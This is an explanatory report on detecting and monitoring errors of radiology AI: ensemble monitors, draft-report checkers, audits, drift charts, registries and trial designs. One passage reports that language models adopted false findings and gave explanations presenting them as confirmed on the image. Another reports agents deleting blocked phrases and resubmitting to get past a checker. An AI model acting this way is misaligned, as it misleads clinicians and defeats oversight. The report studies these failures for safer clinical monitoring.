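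Stanford Medicine's *New AI Monitoring Method Helps Convey When to Trust AI Predictions* compares the EMM to a second opinion. Agreement among all five submodels would be close to proof only if they made their mistakes independently.

If each submodel had an independent 50% chance of catching a haemorrhage that the commercial product had missed, all five would miss about 17 of the 532, or one in 32. They actually all missed 117. Statisticians call such shared mistakes correlated errors. Some haemorrhages are so small or faint that most programs miss them, and all five submodels were trained on the same scans. Nobody outside the company knows whether the commercial product was trained on those scans too.

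The test results show how much the agreement is worth:

odds that the result is wrong, after agreement = odds before × (share of wrong results with full agreement / share of correct results with full agreement)

All five submodels agreed with 22% of the wrong negative results and 55% of the correct ones, so full agreement multiplies the odds of a miss by 0.22 / 0.55, or 0.4. At 5% prevalence, the chance that a negative result is wrong falls from 2.2% to 0.9%. This reduction is useful but much smaller than five independent confirmations would give.

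Radiologists and AI can also miss the same findings. In Järlevi and colleagues' study, product B found 64% of all the haemorrhages but only three of the 24 that the first radiologist had missed. If its errors had been unrelated to the radiologist's, it would have found about 15. Aidoc found 17, compared with an expected figure of about 22. Overall accuracy can be misleading, so a hospital should test a checker on the mistakes it is meant to catch.

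A radiologist may still be a more independent check on AI than another algorithm. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* (2026) examined 26 breast cancers that either AI or human readers had missed. The cancers AI missed had a median size of 9 mm, compared with 21 mm for those people missed. The study included only cancers on which the two disagreed, so it can't show how often both miss the same one. But the size difference suggests that they overlook different things, which is another reason to let radiologists read before they see the AI result.

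Training submodels on different data should also help. When Fang and colleagues monitored an open-source detector, they trained it on half of the public collection and the EMM on the other half. But because both halves came from the same collection, any type of haemorrhage that was rare in one was probably rare in the other.

### Checking draft reports

A draft report can include false findings, omit real ones, name the wrong side, or present a possibility as a certainty. The usual automatic scores compare a draft's wording with a radiologist's report and are poor at detecting such errors. For example, "no pneumothorax" and "small pneumothorax" differ by only one word. The developer's *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model that drafts reports from images, acknowledges that such scores reward wording over clinical correctness.

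Rules can catch some errors without a language model. To check laterality, a program extracts "left" or "right" from each sentence and compares it with the examination request, the image labels and the report's conclusion. To check for omissions, the program compares the draft with the findings of a separate detector and gives a warning if the draft doesn't mention a nodule that the detector marked. Neither check catches a nodule that both the draft and the detector missed.

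A language model can check statements that are hard to write rules for, such as whether "possible" in a source has become "definite" in the draft. *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) tested rules and a language-model checker on six AI agents, which are language models that can look up and write records. For 48 invented cases, the agents completed paperwork such as recording who had been told about an urgent finding. Most cases also had a version with a misleading document, such as a transfer letter that placed a collapsed lung on the wrong side.

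| Safeguards | Attempts with a serious error | Blocks that were justified |
|---|---|---|
| Basic system permissions only | 19.4% | |
| Rules added | 16.7% | 71 of 196 (36%) |
| Rules and language-model checker | 13.2% | 191 of 595 (32%) |

Together, the safeguards prevented about a third of the serious errors. The effect of the rules alone could be due to chance. Two-thirds of the blocks were unnecessary, but these did little harm in the simulation because the agents could revise and resubmit their text. In a reading room, each unnecessary block might interrupt a radiologist.

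A serious error remained in 41 of the 170 attempts (24%) that had at least one justified block, sometimes because the agent deleted the blocked phrase and resubmitted the rest. The researchers also tried a larger model as the checker for two of the agents, but it prevented no more errors. They suggest that the remaining mistakes came from misleading statements that looked well supported, which a better checker would also tend to accept.

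These safeguards only compared text with text. If a draft describes a nodule that isn't on the scan and nothing in the patient's record contradicts it, neither the rules nor the checker will flag it. The experiment supports checks for contradictions within the record, but it can't show how well they would work on drafts written from images.

### Linking sentences to the image

Software can make a draft easier to check by linking each sentence to a region of the image. The radiologist clicks on "nodule in the right upper lobe" and sees the linked region. If it contains only a blood vessel, she can delete the sentence.

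A link derived from a heatmap may be inaccurate, and a misplaced link could lead the radiologist to delete a correct sentence. In Chapagai and colleagues' study, the peak of the better classifier's heatmap fell inside the area that radiologists had outlined for 57.5% of findings. When other radiologists marked a point for the same findings, 88.8% of their points fell inside.

Links help mainly with false positives, because a sentence such as "no pleural effusion" refers to a whole area, and an omitted finding has no sentence to click on.

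### A checker that accepts the finding it should test

Even a language-model checker that can view images may accept a draft's claim when the image contradicts it. Roy and colleagues gave four Claude models 20 yes-or-no questions about radiology images. After a model had answered from the image alone, the researchers gave it a false finding, either through an analysis tool that the model could call or in a sentence attributed to a radiologist.

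The most advanced model first answered 13 of the questions correctly. It switched to the wrong answer on one of these after the tool's false finding, and on ten after the radiologist's. The least advanced model switched in 15 of 18 cases after the tool's false finding and in 16 of 18 after the radiologist's.

The models' explanations rarely revealed the change. In one case, the most advanced model first described the diaphragm as normally curved. After it was given the false claim, it described the curve as lost, in agreement with the radiologist. Someone who read only the final explanation would think the model had confirmed the finding on the image.

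The exact rates mean little because there were only 20 questions. The two versions also differed in more than the source of the finding, because the models had to request the tool's finding but received the radiologist's automatically. Telling the models to check automated findings against the image seemed to reduce the errors, though the improvement could be due to chance.

A safer design would hide the draft from the checker until the checker has listed what it finds on the image and the software has saved that list. The software would then use a simple rule to compare the list with the draft and send any difference to the radiologist, without letting the checker revise its list. This applies second reading to software and should prevent the checker from adopting the draft's mistakes, but both could still miss the same lesion, especially if the same model wrote and checked the draft.

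## Collecting AI errors across cases and returning them to readers

Automatic checks warn about one result at a time. A hospital that collects wrong results from many patients can also learn which errors its software tends to make, notice when a new scanner or software version makes them more common, and warn its radiologists. To identify the wrong results, it needs evidence about each patient besides the software's output, and every kind of evidence misses some errors.

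| Evidence | Errors it can reveal | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist's accept, reject or edit | Those she noticed | Those she and the AI share |
| Final report | Those where the report contradicts the AI | Those she shares with the AI or adopted from it |
| Biopsy | False positives that led to a biopsy | Disease that nobody suspected |
| Later imaging and cancer registries | Misses that she and the AI share, once someone diagnoses the disease | Recent misses and disease that nobody ever diagnoses |
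| Rereading a sample without AI | Shared errors in the sample | Errors outside the sample or too subtle for the second reader |

### Recording what radiologists do with the result

Radiologists can provide the quickest evidence of AI errors by accepting or rejecting each result at the workstation. Luis and colleagues, who tested the detector of unusual chest radiographs described above, also built a review tool for this. Readers who rejected a result chose a reason from a list: incorrect input data, incorrect results or a poor-quality result.

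Accepting meant agreeing with every finding the AI reported, so a reader could accept a result that correctly reported an enlarged heart but missed a cancer. A hospital that wants to collect false negatives should add a separate button for missed findings and let the radiologist mark where each one is.

For draft reports, software can save the draft and the signed version and compare them. Many edits only change the style, so someone has to pick out the ones that add, remove or reverse a finding.

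Radiologists often resist requests to verify AI results while they work, according to *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance*. A hospital could ask radiologists to click only when they disagree with the AI, but then it can't tell whether a radiologist who didn't click agreed or was too busy to respond.

Acceptance rates can also be misleading. At each of two NHS trusts, four readers used Luis and colleagues' tool in ten sessions over three months, reviewing 18 past radiographs each time. Acceptance stayed at about 72% at one trust and rose at the other, from roughly 70% to 83% as estimated by the statistical model. In the abstract, the researchers interpret this rise as a sign of growing automation bias, but they acknowledge that the readers may have learned to trust the AI appropriately. They had no reference standard to tell which had happened,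 and no single reader's change was large enough to cross their alarm limits. Some of the researchers also work for the company that makes the platform.

If readers start accepting more of the AI's results, a hospital could find out why by mixing examinations with known answers into their usual work. If readers accept more correct results but no more wrong ones, they are learning when to trust the AI. If they accept more of both, they are probably checking less.

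### Matching AI results with final reports

Hospitals can avoid the extra clicks by comparing each AI result with the final report. A language model reads the report and answers a fixed question, such as whether it describes a haemorrhage. A program then lists the examinations where the report and the AI result differ.

*A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework* tested this on 29,766 head CT examinations from 14 hospitals. Nine language models processed the impression, the short conclusion at the end of a radiology report. Two radiologists then checked 1,726 impressions, including all those that seemed to contradict the AI product. They could not tell whether 236 of these (14%) described a new haemorrhage. For example, an impression might contain only the words "no change".

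One of the two best models recognised 85% of the clear impressions that reported a haemorrhage, but wrongly flagged 28% of those that didn't. Most of these impressions came from disagreements, so the model would probably do better on ordinary reports. The models often mistook scalp swelling for bleeding inside the skull.

Even a small error rate in the language model matters, because most scans show no haemorrhage. Suppose 500 of 10,000 patients have one and the AI misses 50. If the language model wrongly finds a haemorrhage in 1% of the other 9,500 reports, it can produce as many as 95 false AI misses in addition to the 50 real ones.

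The choice of language model also affected how accurate the AI product seemed. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, the product scored 0.52 when GPT-4o read the reports and 0.57 when all nine models voted. A hospital that changes its language model could therefore record an improvement in its diagnostic AI even though the AI itself has not changed.

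A radiologist should look at the images before anyone counts a disagreement as an AI error. In an earlier study described in the same paper, researchers checked 200 examinations that a haemorrhage detector had flagged and found that the language model had misread only one report. But the sample contained no negative AI results, so the researchers could not find haemorrhages that the detector had missed.

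Report matching suits findings that radiologists routinely mention. Brady and colleagues point out that it may not work for measurements that people can't easily reproduce, or for risk scores that only later events can confirm.

### When the AI has influenced the report

In the head CT study, radiologists could see the AI result while they dictated their reports. The researchers judged the AI against those reports, which are a contaminated reference standard because the AI may have influenced them.

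In the 10,000-mammogram example, the AI marks 51 cancers and misses nine. To estimate how large the effect could be, suppose radiologists report all 51, plus the same share of AI-missed cancers that the Nottingham readers found.

| Reference standard | Cancers it contains | AI misses it reveals | Apparent sensitivity of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 60 | 9 | 85% |
| Reports written without AI | About 57 | About 6 | 89% |
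| Reports written with AI | About 54 | 3 or 4 | 94% |

The software is the same in each row, but it looks better the more radiologists follow it. False positives can go uncounted in the same way. If a radiologist accepts an AI mark on a nipple shadow and reports a nodule, report matching counts the mark as correct.

Brady and colleagues say that radiologists typically identify such failures before finalising their reports. That is too optimistic for false negatives, since the median Nottingham reader missed 61% of the cancers the AI missed.

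A reference standard can distort conclusions even if nobody saw the AI result while creating it. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) had 51 high-school students look for osteoarthritis on 50 knee radiographs, with and without AI. AI raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3% (p = 0.002), measured against the labels in the public collection that supplied the images.

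The researchers then had a radiologist and two trainees grade the same images. This panel considered 23 of them indeterminate. On the other 27, accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, which could easily be chance (p = 0.18).

The AI was trained on the collection's labels, and the students mostly learned from it to give the same answers as those labels. Most of its apparent benefit came from the 23 indeterminate images, where seeing the AI result raised the students' score by 7.7 percentage points, compared with 2.5 points on the other images.

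The choice of standard also changed which decisions counted as over-reliance. For two images, the collection's labels and the AI's results both indicated no osteoarthritis, but the panel judged that it was present. Students agreed with the AI 51 times on these images. All 51 decisions were correct according to the collection's labels, but if the panel's labels are used instead, the students had followed a wrong AI result.

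The panel was not clearly the better standard, because its members often disagreed with each other. The students had no medical training, so the effect may differ in size for radiologists. Still, the experiment illustrates how a reference standard can hide errors it shares with the AI.

The best protection is to have a radiologist's opinion that the AI couldn't have influenced. With second reading, the radiologist records one before seeing the AI result, so the hospital can compare the two without any extra reading. With concurrent reading, the AI result is visible from the start, so someone has to reread a sample of examinations without it.

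### Learning from later diagnoses

Biopsies provide stronger evidence than reports, but mostly about positive results. A woman whose mammogram looked normal to both the radiologist and the AI doesn't get a biopsy, so a database of biopsies can make the software appear to miss few cancers.

To find shared misses, a hospital can start with patients who have since been diagnosed with cancer and look up their earlier images and AI results. This is far more efficient than searching all the negative results. In the 10,000-mammogram example, 60 women have cancer and the AI misses nine of them. Once all 60 had been diagnosed, checking their AI results would reveal all nine misses. A random sample of 60 negative results would probably contain none.

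Tugwell-Allsup and colleagues used this approach for lung cancer, running AI on radiographs taken up to six years before the diagnosis. In one case, the AI marked a nodule in the lower right lung on a radiograph whose original report described no abnormality. A CT showed advanced cancer there almost four years later.

A hospital's records miss patients who are diagnosed elsewhere. Linking the records to a cancer registry can find many of these patients, but the hospital has to wait for the cancers to appear and for the registry to record them. By then the hospital may have replaced the AI software, so it should store each AI result with the software version that produced it. Luis and colleagues' platform kept its raw monitoring data for only 30 days, and they lost one trust's data before they could analyse it.

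A cancer found later may not have been visible on an earlier image, so reviewers have to decide whether the AI could reasonably have detected it. Reviewers who know where the cancer later appeared may see signs that nobody could have recognised at the time. Their judgement is fairer if they see the images mixed with those of healthy patients and aren't told which are which.

### Auditing examinations that both called negative

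A hospital that doesn't want to wait for later diagnoses can reread some of the examinations that both the radiologist and the AI called negative. Finding no errors in this sample doesn't rule out errors in the examinations that weren't reread.

Suppose a radiologist rereads 300 randomly chosen examinations and finds no missed disease. If 1% of all agreed negatives were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The audit therefore makes a miss rate above 1% unlikely, but a rate of 0.5% would remain quite plausible. When an audit finds no misses, a good approximation is

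upper 95% limit on the miss rate ≈ 3 / number of examinations reread

| Examinations reread, with no misses found | Upper limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,500 | 0.2% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A limit of 1% is useless in breast screening, where only about 0.6% of women have cancer. Even if the radiologist and the AI missed every cancer, an audit of 300 mammograms would quite often find no cancers.

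In the 10,000-mammogram example, radiologists who performed like the Nottingham readers with AI would leave five or six cancers among roughly 9,000 agreed negatives. An auditor would have to reread about 3,800 of those mammograms to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

The calculation also assumes that the auditor finds every miss in the sample. If she finds only 71% of them, an audit of 300 examinations that turns up no misses puts the upper limit on the miss rate at about 1.4%, not 1%. Auditors should read the examinations without seeing the AI result, or they may repeat the original mistake.

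These limits hold only if the sample is random. *A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software* (Pettet, West and colleagues, 2024) drew its sample at random from urgent head CT examinations at 44 UK hospitals. Hospitals without a large auditing budget could pool their samples in a similar way.

### Choosing examinations that are more likely to be wrong

Errors are easiest to find where the AI and the radiologist's report disagree. *Deep learning algorithm in detecting intracranial hemorrhages on emergency computed tomographies* compared an AI's results with routine reports for 4,946 head CT examinations. The two disagreed on 162, so only 3% of the examinations had to be reread. The review confirmed a haemorrhage in 62 of them, of which the AI had missed 33 and the reports 29.

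But this approach leaves out the 4,579 examinations that both called negative. A rough estimate is possible because both found a haemorrhage in 205 examinations. If the radiologists and the AI made their misses independently,

haemorrhages that both missed ≈ 33 × 29 / 205 = 4.7

The true number is probably higher, because a faint haemorrhage is hard for both the radiologist and the AI to see. If there were five, a random sample of 300 agreed negatives would have only about a 28% chance of including even one.

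A hospital can improve those odds by choosing agreed negatives that have another warning sign, such as a score just below the threshold, a poor-quality image, or a patient who soon returns with the same symptoms. A second algorithm can also help. With the Ensembled Monitoring Model at a prevalence of 5%, about 22% of red negative results were wrong, compared with 2.2% of all negative results. An auditor who reread only the red ones would find about ten times as many AI misses per scan, although radiologists would already have reported some of them.

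Targeted samples are good for finding errors but misleading as a measure of how common they are. Suppose a hospital has 9,000 agreed negatives, and a second algorithm disputes 500 of them. An auditor rereads 250 from each group:

| Agreed negatives | Total | Reread | Misses found | Estimated misses in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed by the second algorithm | 500 | 250 | 5 | 10 |
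| Not disputed | 8,500 | 250 | 0 | 0, but up to about 100 |

Scaling up each group separately gives an estimate of ten misses. Applying the combined rate of five misses in 500 examinations, or 1%, to all the examinations would wrongly give 90. But the second group is so large that it could contain about 100 more misses even if its sample had none. A hospital therefore needs a targeted sample to learn what kinds of errors occur and a large random sample to learn how many there are.

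### Dashboards and drift

A dashboard adds up the results and breaks them down by scanner, site, patient group and software version. Its main purpose is to reveal drift, a change in the software's performance over time. Brady and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a haemorrhage detector whose overall performance at a hospital drops. The breakdown shows that the drop comes from a single CT scanner and began after that scanner was upgraded.

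In practice, miss rates rarely show clearly whether a machine is at fault, because each rate is based on few cancers. Suppose a screening service finds 60 cancers a year, 15 on each of four mammography machines, and the AI misses 15% of cancers on all of them. In about 22% of years, at least one machine would have five or more misses by chance alone. The dashboard would then show a miss rate of 33% or higher for a machine with nothing wrong. The dashboard should show the number of cases beside each rate, and the hospital should look at the images before concluding that the machine is at fault.

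Errors also accumulate slowly. In *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*, one haemorrhage product had 19 false negatives among 1,071 CT examinations over more than 15 months. That is about one a month, so a hospital would need many months to notice that the rate had doubled.

Some drift charts avoid this delay by watching what the AI reports, without asking whether it is right. Luis and colleagues used a risk-adjusted cumulative sum chart for each finding:

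1. From baseline cases, a statistical model learns how often the AI reports the finding in patients of each age and sex.
2. For each new patient, the model gives the expected probability of a positive result, p.
3. To detect a doubling of the odds, the chart adds log(2 / (1 + p)) after a positive result and log(1 / (1 + p)) after a negative one.
4. If the running total crosses a limit, the chart raises an alarm.

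When p is 10%, each positive result adds 0.60 to the total and each negative one subtracts 0.095. If the AI keeps reporting the finding in 10 of every 100 patients, the total tends to fall by 2.6 per 100 patients. If the odds double, the AI reports the finding in about 18 of every 100, and the total rises by 3.1. A second chart tests for a halving of the odds.

The researchers set each limit to give a false alarm about 5% of the time. With 40 charts, a hospital should expect about two false alarms even if nothing has changed. Luis and colleagues saw four alarms across two products, including one for masses in the centre of the chest, and say some may be due to chance.

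These charts detect sudden changes in the number of flags well. For example, the two makes of mammography machine mentioned earlier had 23.5% and 5.0% of their examinations flagged. A hospital that switched from one to the other would see the difference within a few hundred examinations.

Charts of positive results are much worse at detecting a rise in missed cancers. If the AI's sensitivity in the 10,000-mammogram example fell from 85% to 70%, it would miss 18 cancers instead of nine, but the number of women it flagged would fall only from 1,045 to 1,036. The charts could not distinguish so small a drop from ordinary variation.

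A dashboard should also count the examinations for which the software produced no result. Brady and colleagues recommend monitoring these failures because they can reveal faults in how images reach the software. The system in the head CT study did not record them.

### A national registry

Hospitals that pool their results can detect problems that would take each of them years to notice alone. The American College of Radiology (2026) runs a registry called Assess-AI for this purpose. Hospitals submit AI results, report text, patient demographics and details of the scanner and software version. A language model extracts the findings from each report, and the registry calculates how often they match the AI's results.

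According to the American College of Radiology's *Assess-AI FAQs*, each hospital can compare its agreement rate with the national figure and with similar hospitals. Fees range from $1,500 to $12,500, depending on the number of radiologists and sites, and newcomers also pay a $500 registration fee. Hospitals can also examine their own disagreements in a separate local program.

In 2026 the registry supported 12 uses, including haemorrhage, pulmonary embolism, pneumothorax and neck fractures. It doesn't cover breast cancer or lung nodules, so it can't yet help with many of the errors that radiologists find hardest to catch.

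The College calls the findings "surrogate ground truth" because a language model infers them from radiologists' reports. The more serious weakness is that the radiologists may have seen the AI result before writing those reports. If a hospital's reports agree with the software unusually often, the software may suit its patients, or its radiologists may follow the software too readily. Comparing the hospital with the national average can't separate these explanations, because the average has the same problem. It would help to have radiologists at a few participating hospitals reread a random sample of exams without AI.

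The registry's main strength is its potential to reveal changes in agreement. If agreement falls at many hospitals soon after they install the same update, the update is a likely cause. The College has published a technical description of the registry, but its announcement includes no error rates or examples of problems found through the registry.

### Telling radiologists what has changed

The error rates that radiologists see beside each score, described earlier, should come from the current software version and show the date they were calculated. After an update, the hospital should remove the old rates until it has new ones, because a precise but outdated figure could be worse than no figure.

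Brady and colleagues recommend retesting software at least once a year and whenever the vendor releases a new version. In an editorial that Hall quotes, Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna recommends regular tests on a separate set of examinations that represents the hospital's patients.

Before putting an update into use, a hospital can run the old and new versions on the same archived examinations. It then needs to review only those where their results differ. If the new version misses cancers that the old one caught, radiologists should see those images before they start using it.

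A hospital can't use archived images to test the AI on a new scanner, because they all come from the old ones. It has to use new examinations, and until it has enough of them, radiologists should know that the usual error rates may not apply. An alert could read, "New scanner in room 2 since Monday. The AI is flagging half as many nodules there as in room 1. Don't rely on its negative results."

The alert should appear on the affected examinations, since a radiologist may forget an email by the time she reads them. Alerts should also be rare, or she will learn to ignore them. For serious problems, the hospital needs a rule for switching the software off. In a practice parameter (a guide to good practice) approved in 2026, the American College of Radiology tells hospitals to define such rules.

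### Galleries of typical errors

Radiologists can learn more from five images of scapulae that the software marked as nodules than from a figure such as "5% of positive results are scapula shadows". Brady and colleagues suggest sorting a product's false positives, and where possible its false negatives, into categories before introducing the product, and using the sorted errors to prepare radiologists.

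Tugwell-Allsup and colleagues' collection shows what such a gallery could look like, but most of its cases are cancers that the AI marked and a radiologist missed. Several are false positives, and hardly any are cancers that the AI missed. Radiologists who learned from this selection might trust the software's negative results too much.

A hospital's gallery should include plenty of false negatives, even though they are harder to collect. It could first show each missed cancer unmarked, among normal images, and reveal the location only after the radiologist has searched. This would let her practise the search she needs in routine reading. Nobody has tested whether such practice raises the correction rate.

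### Training before first use

Training can improve what radiologists know about the software, but the evidence that it helps them correct errors is weak. *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists’ Trust* (Ewals, Heesterbeek and colleagues, 2024) tested two tutorials with 20 radiologists from seven Dutch hospitals. Both explained the strengths and common errors of an AI for lung nodules, using three CT scans that included false positives and false negatives. One also included questions, with feedback on the answers.

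The radiologists answered an average of 5.7 of 11 questions about the AI correctly before the tutorial and 8.6 after it. The two versions worked about equally well. Using the AI on seven more scans did not improve the scores further, which suggests radiologists won't pick up a product's weaknesses just by using it for a short time.

On those seven scans, the radiologists gave their own assessment, saw the AI result and could then change their answers. They gave the correct follow-up advice in 94 of 140 assessments before seeing the AI result and in 100 afterwards. The type of tutorial did not significantly affect how often they changed their answers. Because everyone received a tutorial, the study can't show whether training improved their decisions.

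Half of the radiologists also saw the size, edges and other features of each nodule as an explanation of the AI's result. Their trust in the AI fell during the test, while the other group's did not change significantly. Some had noticed that the AI gave different cancer probabilities to nodules with similar features. Ewals and colleagues say the loss of trust may have been appropriate because the AI was imperfect. But two radiologists had written the feature descriptions by hand, so the inconsistencies don't show how a real explanation would perform.

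In 82 assessments, the AI result also changed how confident radiologists were in the nodules they had found, and in 75 of those their confidence rose. All seven patients had lung cancer, and the AI had marked at least one false nodule in four of them. The study doesn't report how often radiologists rejected the false nodules, which would be the best test of the tutorials.

Some training just reminds people to question the AI. Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu (2024), in *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, tested a prompt of this kind with 20 general physicians in Japan. The physicians read 20 written medical histories, each with ten possible diagnoses from an AI. For half of the patients, the correct diagnosis was not on the list. Ten physicians had to say whether they thought the list included the correct diagnosis, and the other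 ten were not asked.

The prompted physicians diagnosed 41.5% of the cases correctly, compared with 46% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. They recognised 87 of 100 lists that contained the correct diagnosis, but only 36 of 100 that didn't. So the prompt made them consider whether the AI was wrong, but didn't help them tell whether it was.

The physicians were not reading images, and nobody told them whether their judgments had been right. This is only indirect evidence about radiologists, but it suggests that a general warning to be careful is less useful than examples with known outcomes. New staff will need the same training, and everyone will need an update when the software's typical errors change.

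### Legal duties to monitor

Much of this work is still voluntary. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* reports that US and EU rules require manufacturers to monitor their products after sale, while hospitals can draw on various standards and frameworks. In the United States, no rule requires continuous monitoring in radiology practice, according to *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging*.

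The EU AI Act gives hospitals duties of their own. It calls organisations that use AI in their work "deployers", and Article 26 sets out what they must do with high-risk systems. This category includes most diagnostic AI, because an independent body has to assess it before sale. A hospital must:

- follow the manufacturer's instructions for use
- assign human oversight to people with the necessary training, competence and authority
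- monitor how the system works, and inform the manufacturer about relevant problems
- suspend use and notify the authorities if it has reason to think the system poses a risk to health or safety
- report serious incidents
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, where it controls them.

Article 14 also requires manufacturers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias and can disregard or override a result.

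These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. In July 2026, The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* reported that an amending law had moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

The Act doesn't say how many examinations a hospital must audit or what miss rate is acceptable. A hospital might therefore comply by logging only the cases where the radiologist and the AI disagreed, which would never reveal a cancer that both had missed.

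## Testing whether the support works in clinical practice

A hospital can test whether adding a warning, a box or an error rate to its AI display helps radiologists catch more of the AI's mistakes. It has to keep the AI the same, change only the support, and compare how often radiologists correct those mistakes. It also has to measure the drawbacks, which are correct AI results that radiologists overrule, extra recalls and added reading time.

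Hospitals have skipped this kind of testing before. Pesapane points out that US hospitals adopted CAD widely, years before studies of hundreds of thousands of women failed to find the expected benefit. He argues that researchers should evaluate the radiologist and the software as a pair. A test of support compares two such pairs that differ only in what the radiologist sees.

### A display that makes readers distrust everything

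A radiologist who dismisses every flag corrects every false positive. A display that printed "The AI is wrong" beside every result would therefore do well on a test that measures only corrections.

A milder version of the problem is easier to overlook. Suppose radiologists read the 10,000 mammograms from the earlier example, catch 40% of the nine cancers the AI missed, and needlessly recall 2% of the 8,946 healthy women with a negative AI result. One hospital adds "The AI may have missed something" to every negative result. Another shows the warning only when there is a specific reason for doubt, such as poor image quality or a conflicting result from a second algorithm. In both hospitals, radiologists then catch 60% of the cancers the AI missed.

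| Warning | Missed cancers corrected | Healthy women recalled despite a negative AI result | Extra recalls per extra cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | 179 | |
| On every negative result | 5.4 | 626 | 248 |
| On selected negative results | 5.4 | 224 | 25 |

Without a warning, radiologists are 20 times as likely to overrule a wrong negative result as a correct one (40% against 2%). The general warning lowers that ratio to about nine, and the selective one raises it to 24. If radiologists only become more willing to recall women, the ratio will usually fall. If the correction rate and the ratio both rise, the display has probably helped them tell wrong results from right ones.

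The Nottingham test set was too small to reveal this difference. It included only six healthy women with a correct AI result, so the ten readers made 60 readings of these cases. A rise in needless recalls from 2% to 7% would have meant three more recalls.

Positive results raise the same concern. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) quotes a warning from Chen and colleagues that recalls would rise markedly if radiologists felt compelled to recall every woman whom the AI placed at intermediate risk. A fair test therefore needs several measures:

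| Measure | What could go unnoticed without it |
|---|---|
| Correction rate for AI misses | Readers search less where the AI shows nothing |
| Correction rate for false positives | Readers accept false marks |
| Wrongful overrules of positive results | Readers dismiss cancers that the AI marked |
| Wrongful overrules of negative results | Readers recall more healthy women |
| Reading time | Readers are too busy to use the support |
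| Results for each reader | The average hides one reader who does much worse |

Tests of this support should pay more attention to how much of radiologists' time it takes. In Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), Langlotz says that detection and triage software can slow radiologists down because they have to work out which detections are true. Support that gives them something else to check could slow them down further.

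### Four ways to run the test

| Design | What radiologists see | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader study with planted errors | AI results on a fixed set of cases, with and without the support | Correction rates and wrongful overrules on cases with known answers | Readers know it is a test, and AI errors are far too common |
| Silent trial | No AI result | How often the AI is wrong on local patients | Nothing about how radiologists respond |
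| Staged introduction | The usual AI, with the support added on a set date | Changes in routine care | Other things change at the same time |
| Randomised interface in live work | The usual AI, with chance deciding whether the support appears | The effect of the support itself | AI misses are rare and take years to confirm |

### Reader studies with planted errors

A reader study is the only quick way to measure how radiologists respond to many AI misses. Researchers can use real or invented errors, but real ones are better because invented ones may involve lesions that the AI would never miss or that any radiologist would spot.

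Readers behave differently when they know researchers are watching. In a study, no patient will be harmed if they miss a cancer, and nobody will complain about an unnecessary recall. They may also search harder because they expect trick cases. These effects matter less if they are the same with and without the support, but a warning that helps an alert volunteer may not help a tired radiologist at the end of a shift.

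An enriched test set causes a related problem because readers soon learn that the AI is often wrong. The large gain for the three-zone display came from such a set. Researchers can lessen the problem by adding many more cases that the AI got right, but this lengthens the session.

Order effects, which made the Nottingham and Brown University results harder to interpret, are easier to avoid. Researchers can have half the readers start with the support and the other half without it. They can also divide the cases so that nobody sees the same one twice. For example, Reader 1 would see the first half of the cases with the support and the second half without it, and Reader 2 would do the reverse.

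The number of error cases matters as well as the number of readings. Ten readers and 14 missed cancers produce 140 readings, but if all ten readers catch one unusual cancer only when they have the support, that cancer alone raises the correction rate by seven percentage points.

### Silent trials

In a silent trial, the AI analyses patients' images during routine care but nobody sees its results. *AI catches aneurysms hiding in brain scans* (Russo) describes one at Northwell Health, a US hospital network, where an Aidoc product processed 3,856 CT scans of the brain's arteries. Neuroradiologists reviewed the scans on which the AI and the radiologist's report differed.

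The AI found 55 aneurysms that the radiologists' reports had missed, and raised 46 false alarms. The radiologists found 30 aneurysms that the AI had missed. The published percentages imply that another 110 were found by both, so the reports contained 140 aneurysms, and adding the AI's 55 would raise detection by 39%.

These alerts could add at most that 39% to the reports, and only if radiologists accepted all 55 correct alerts and still reported all 30 aneurysms that the AI had missed. If they accepted 80% of the alerts and no longer reported a third of the 30 because the AI hadn't flagged them, they would report 34 more aneurysms, a gain of 24%. No radiologist in the study saw an alert, although Imaging Technology News' *Real-World Study* (2026) carries the headline that AI "helps radiologists detect more brain aneurysms".

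The reviewers also looked only at cases where the AI and the radiologists disagreed. If the two missed aneurysms independently, the estimate used earlier for haemorrhages suggests that there were about 15 more aneurysms that both missed (55 × 30 / 110). The AI's sensitivity would then be 79% instead of the reported 85%, and the radiologists' would be 67% instead of 72%.

A silent trial is still a good first step. It supplies real AI errors for a later reader study, and researchers can test an automatic checker by counting how many of those errors it flags. It can also show that a threshold doesn't suit local patients. Google's mammography AI ran silently on 9,266 examinations at 12 NHS sites, after a study of 115,973 past mammograms. According to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, the live data differed enough from the earlier data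 that the threshold needed recalibrating, so error rates calculated from the old mammograms could have misled radiologists.

### Staged introduction

Hospitals rarely introduce new software everywhere at once, so they can compare results before and after. An early mammography study shows what can go wrong. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists detect more breast cancers* reports that a group of radiologists found 4.54 cancers per 1,000 before they had AI and 5.78 afterwards.

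Only two of the five radiologists used the AI in the second period. Graewingholt, who presented the study, said that he couldn't convince the others. Radiologists who volunteer for new software may differ from their colleagues in skill or enthusiasm. The first period also had 322,793 readings, while the second had only 30,824. The second ran from July 2019 to August 2020, so it included the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, which could have changed who came for screening.

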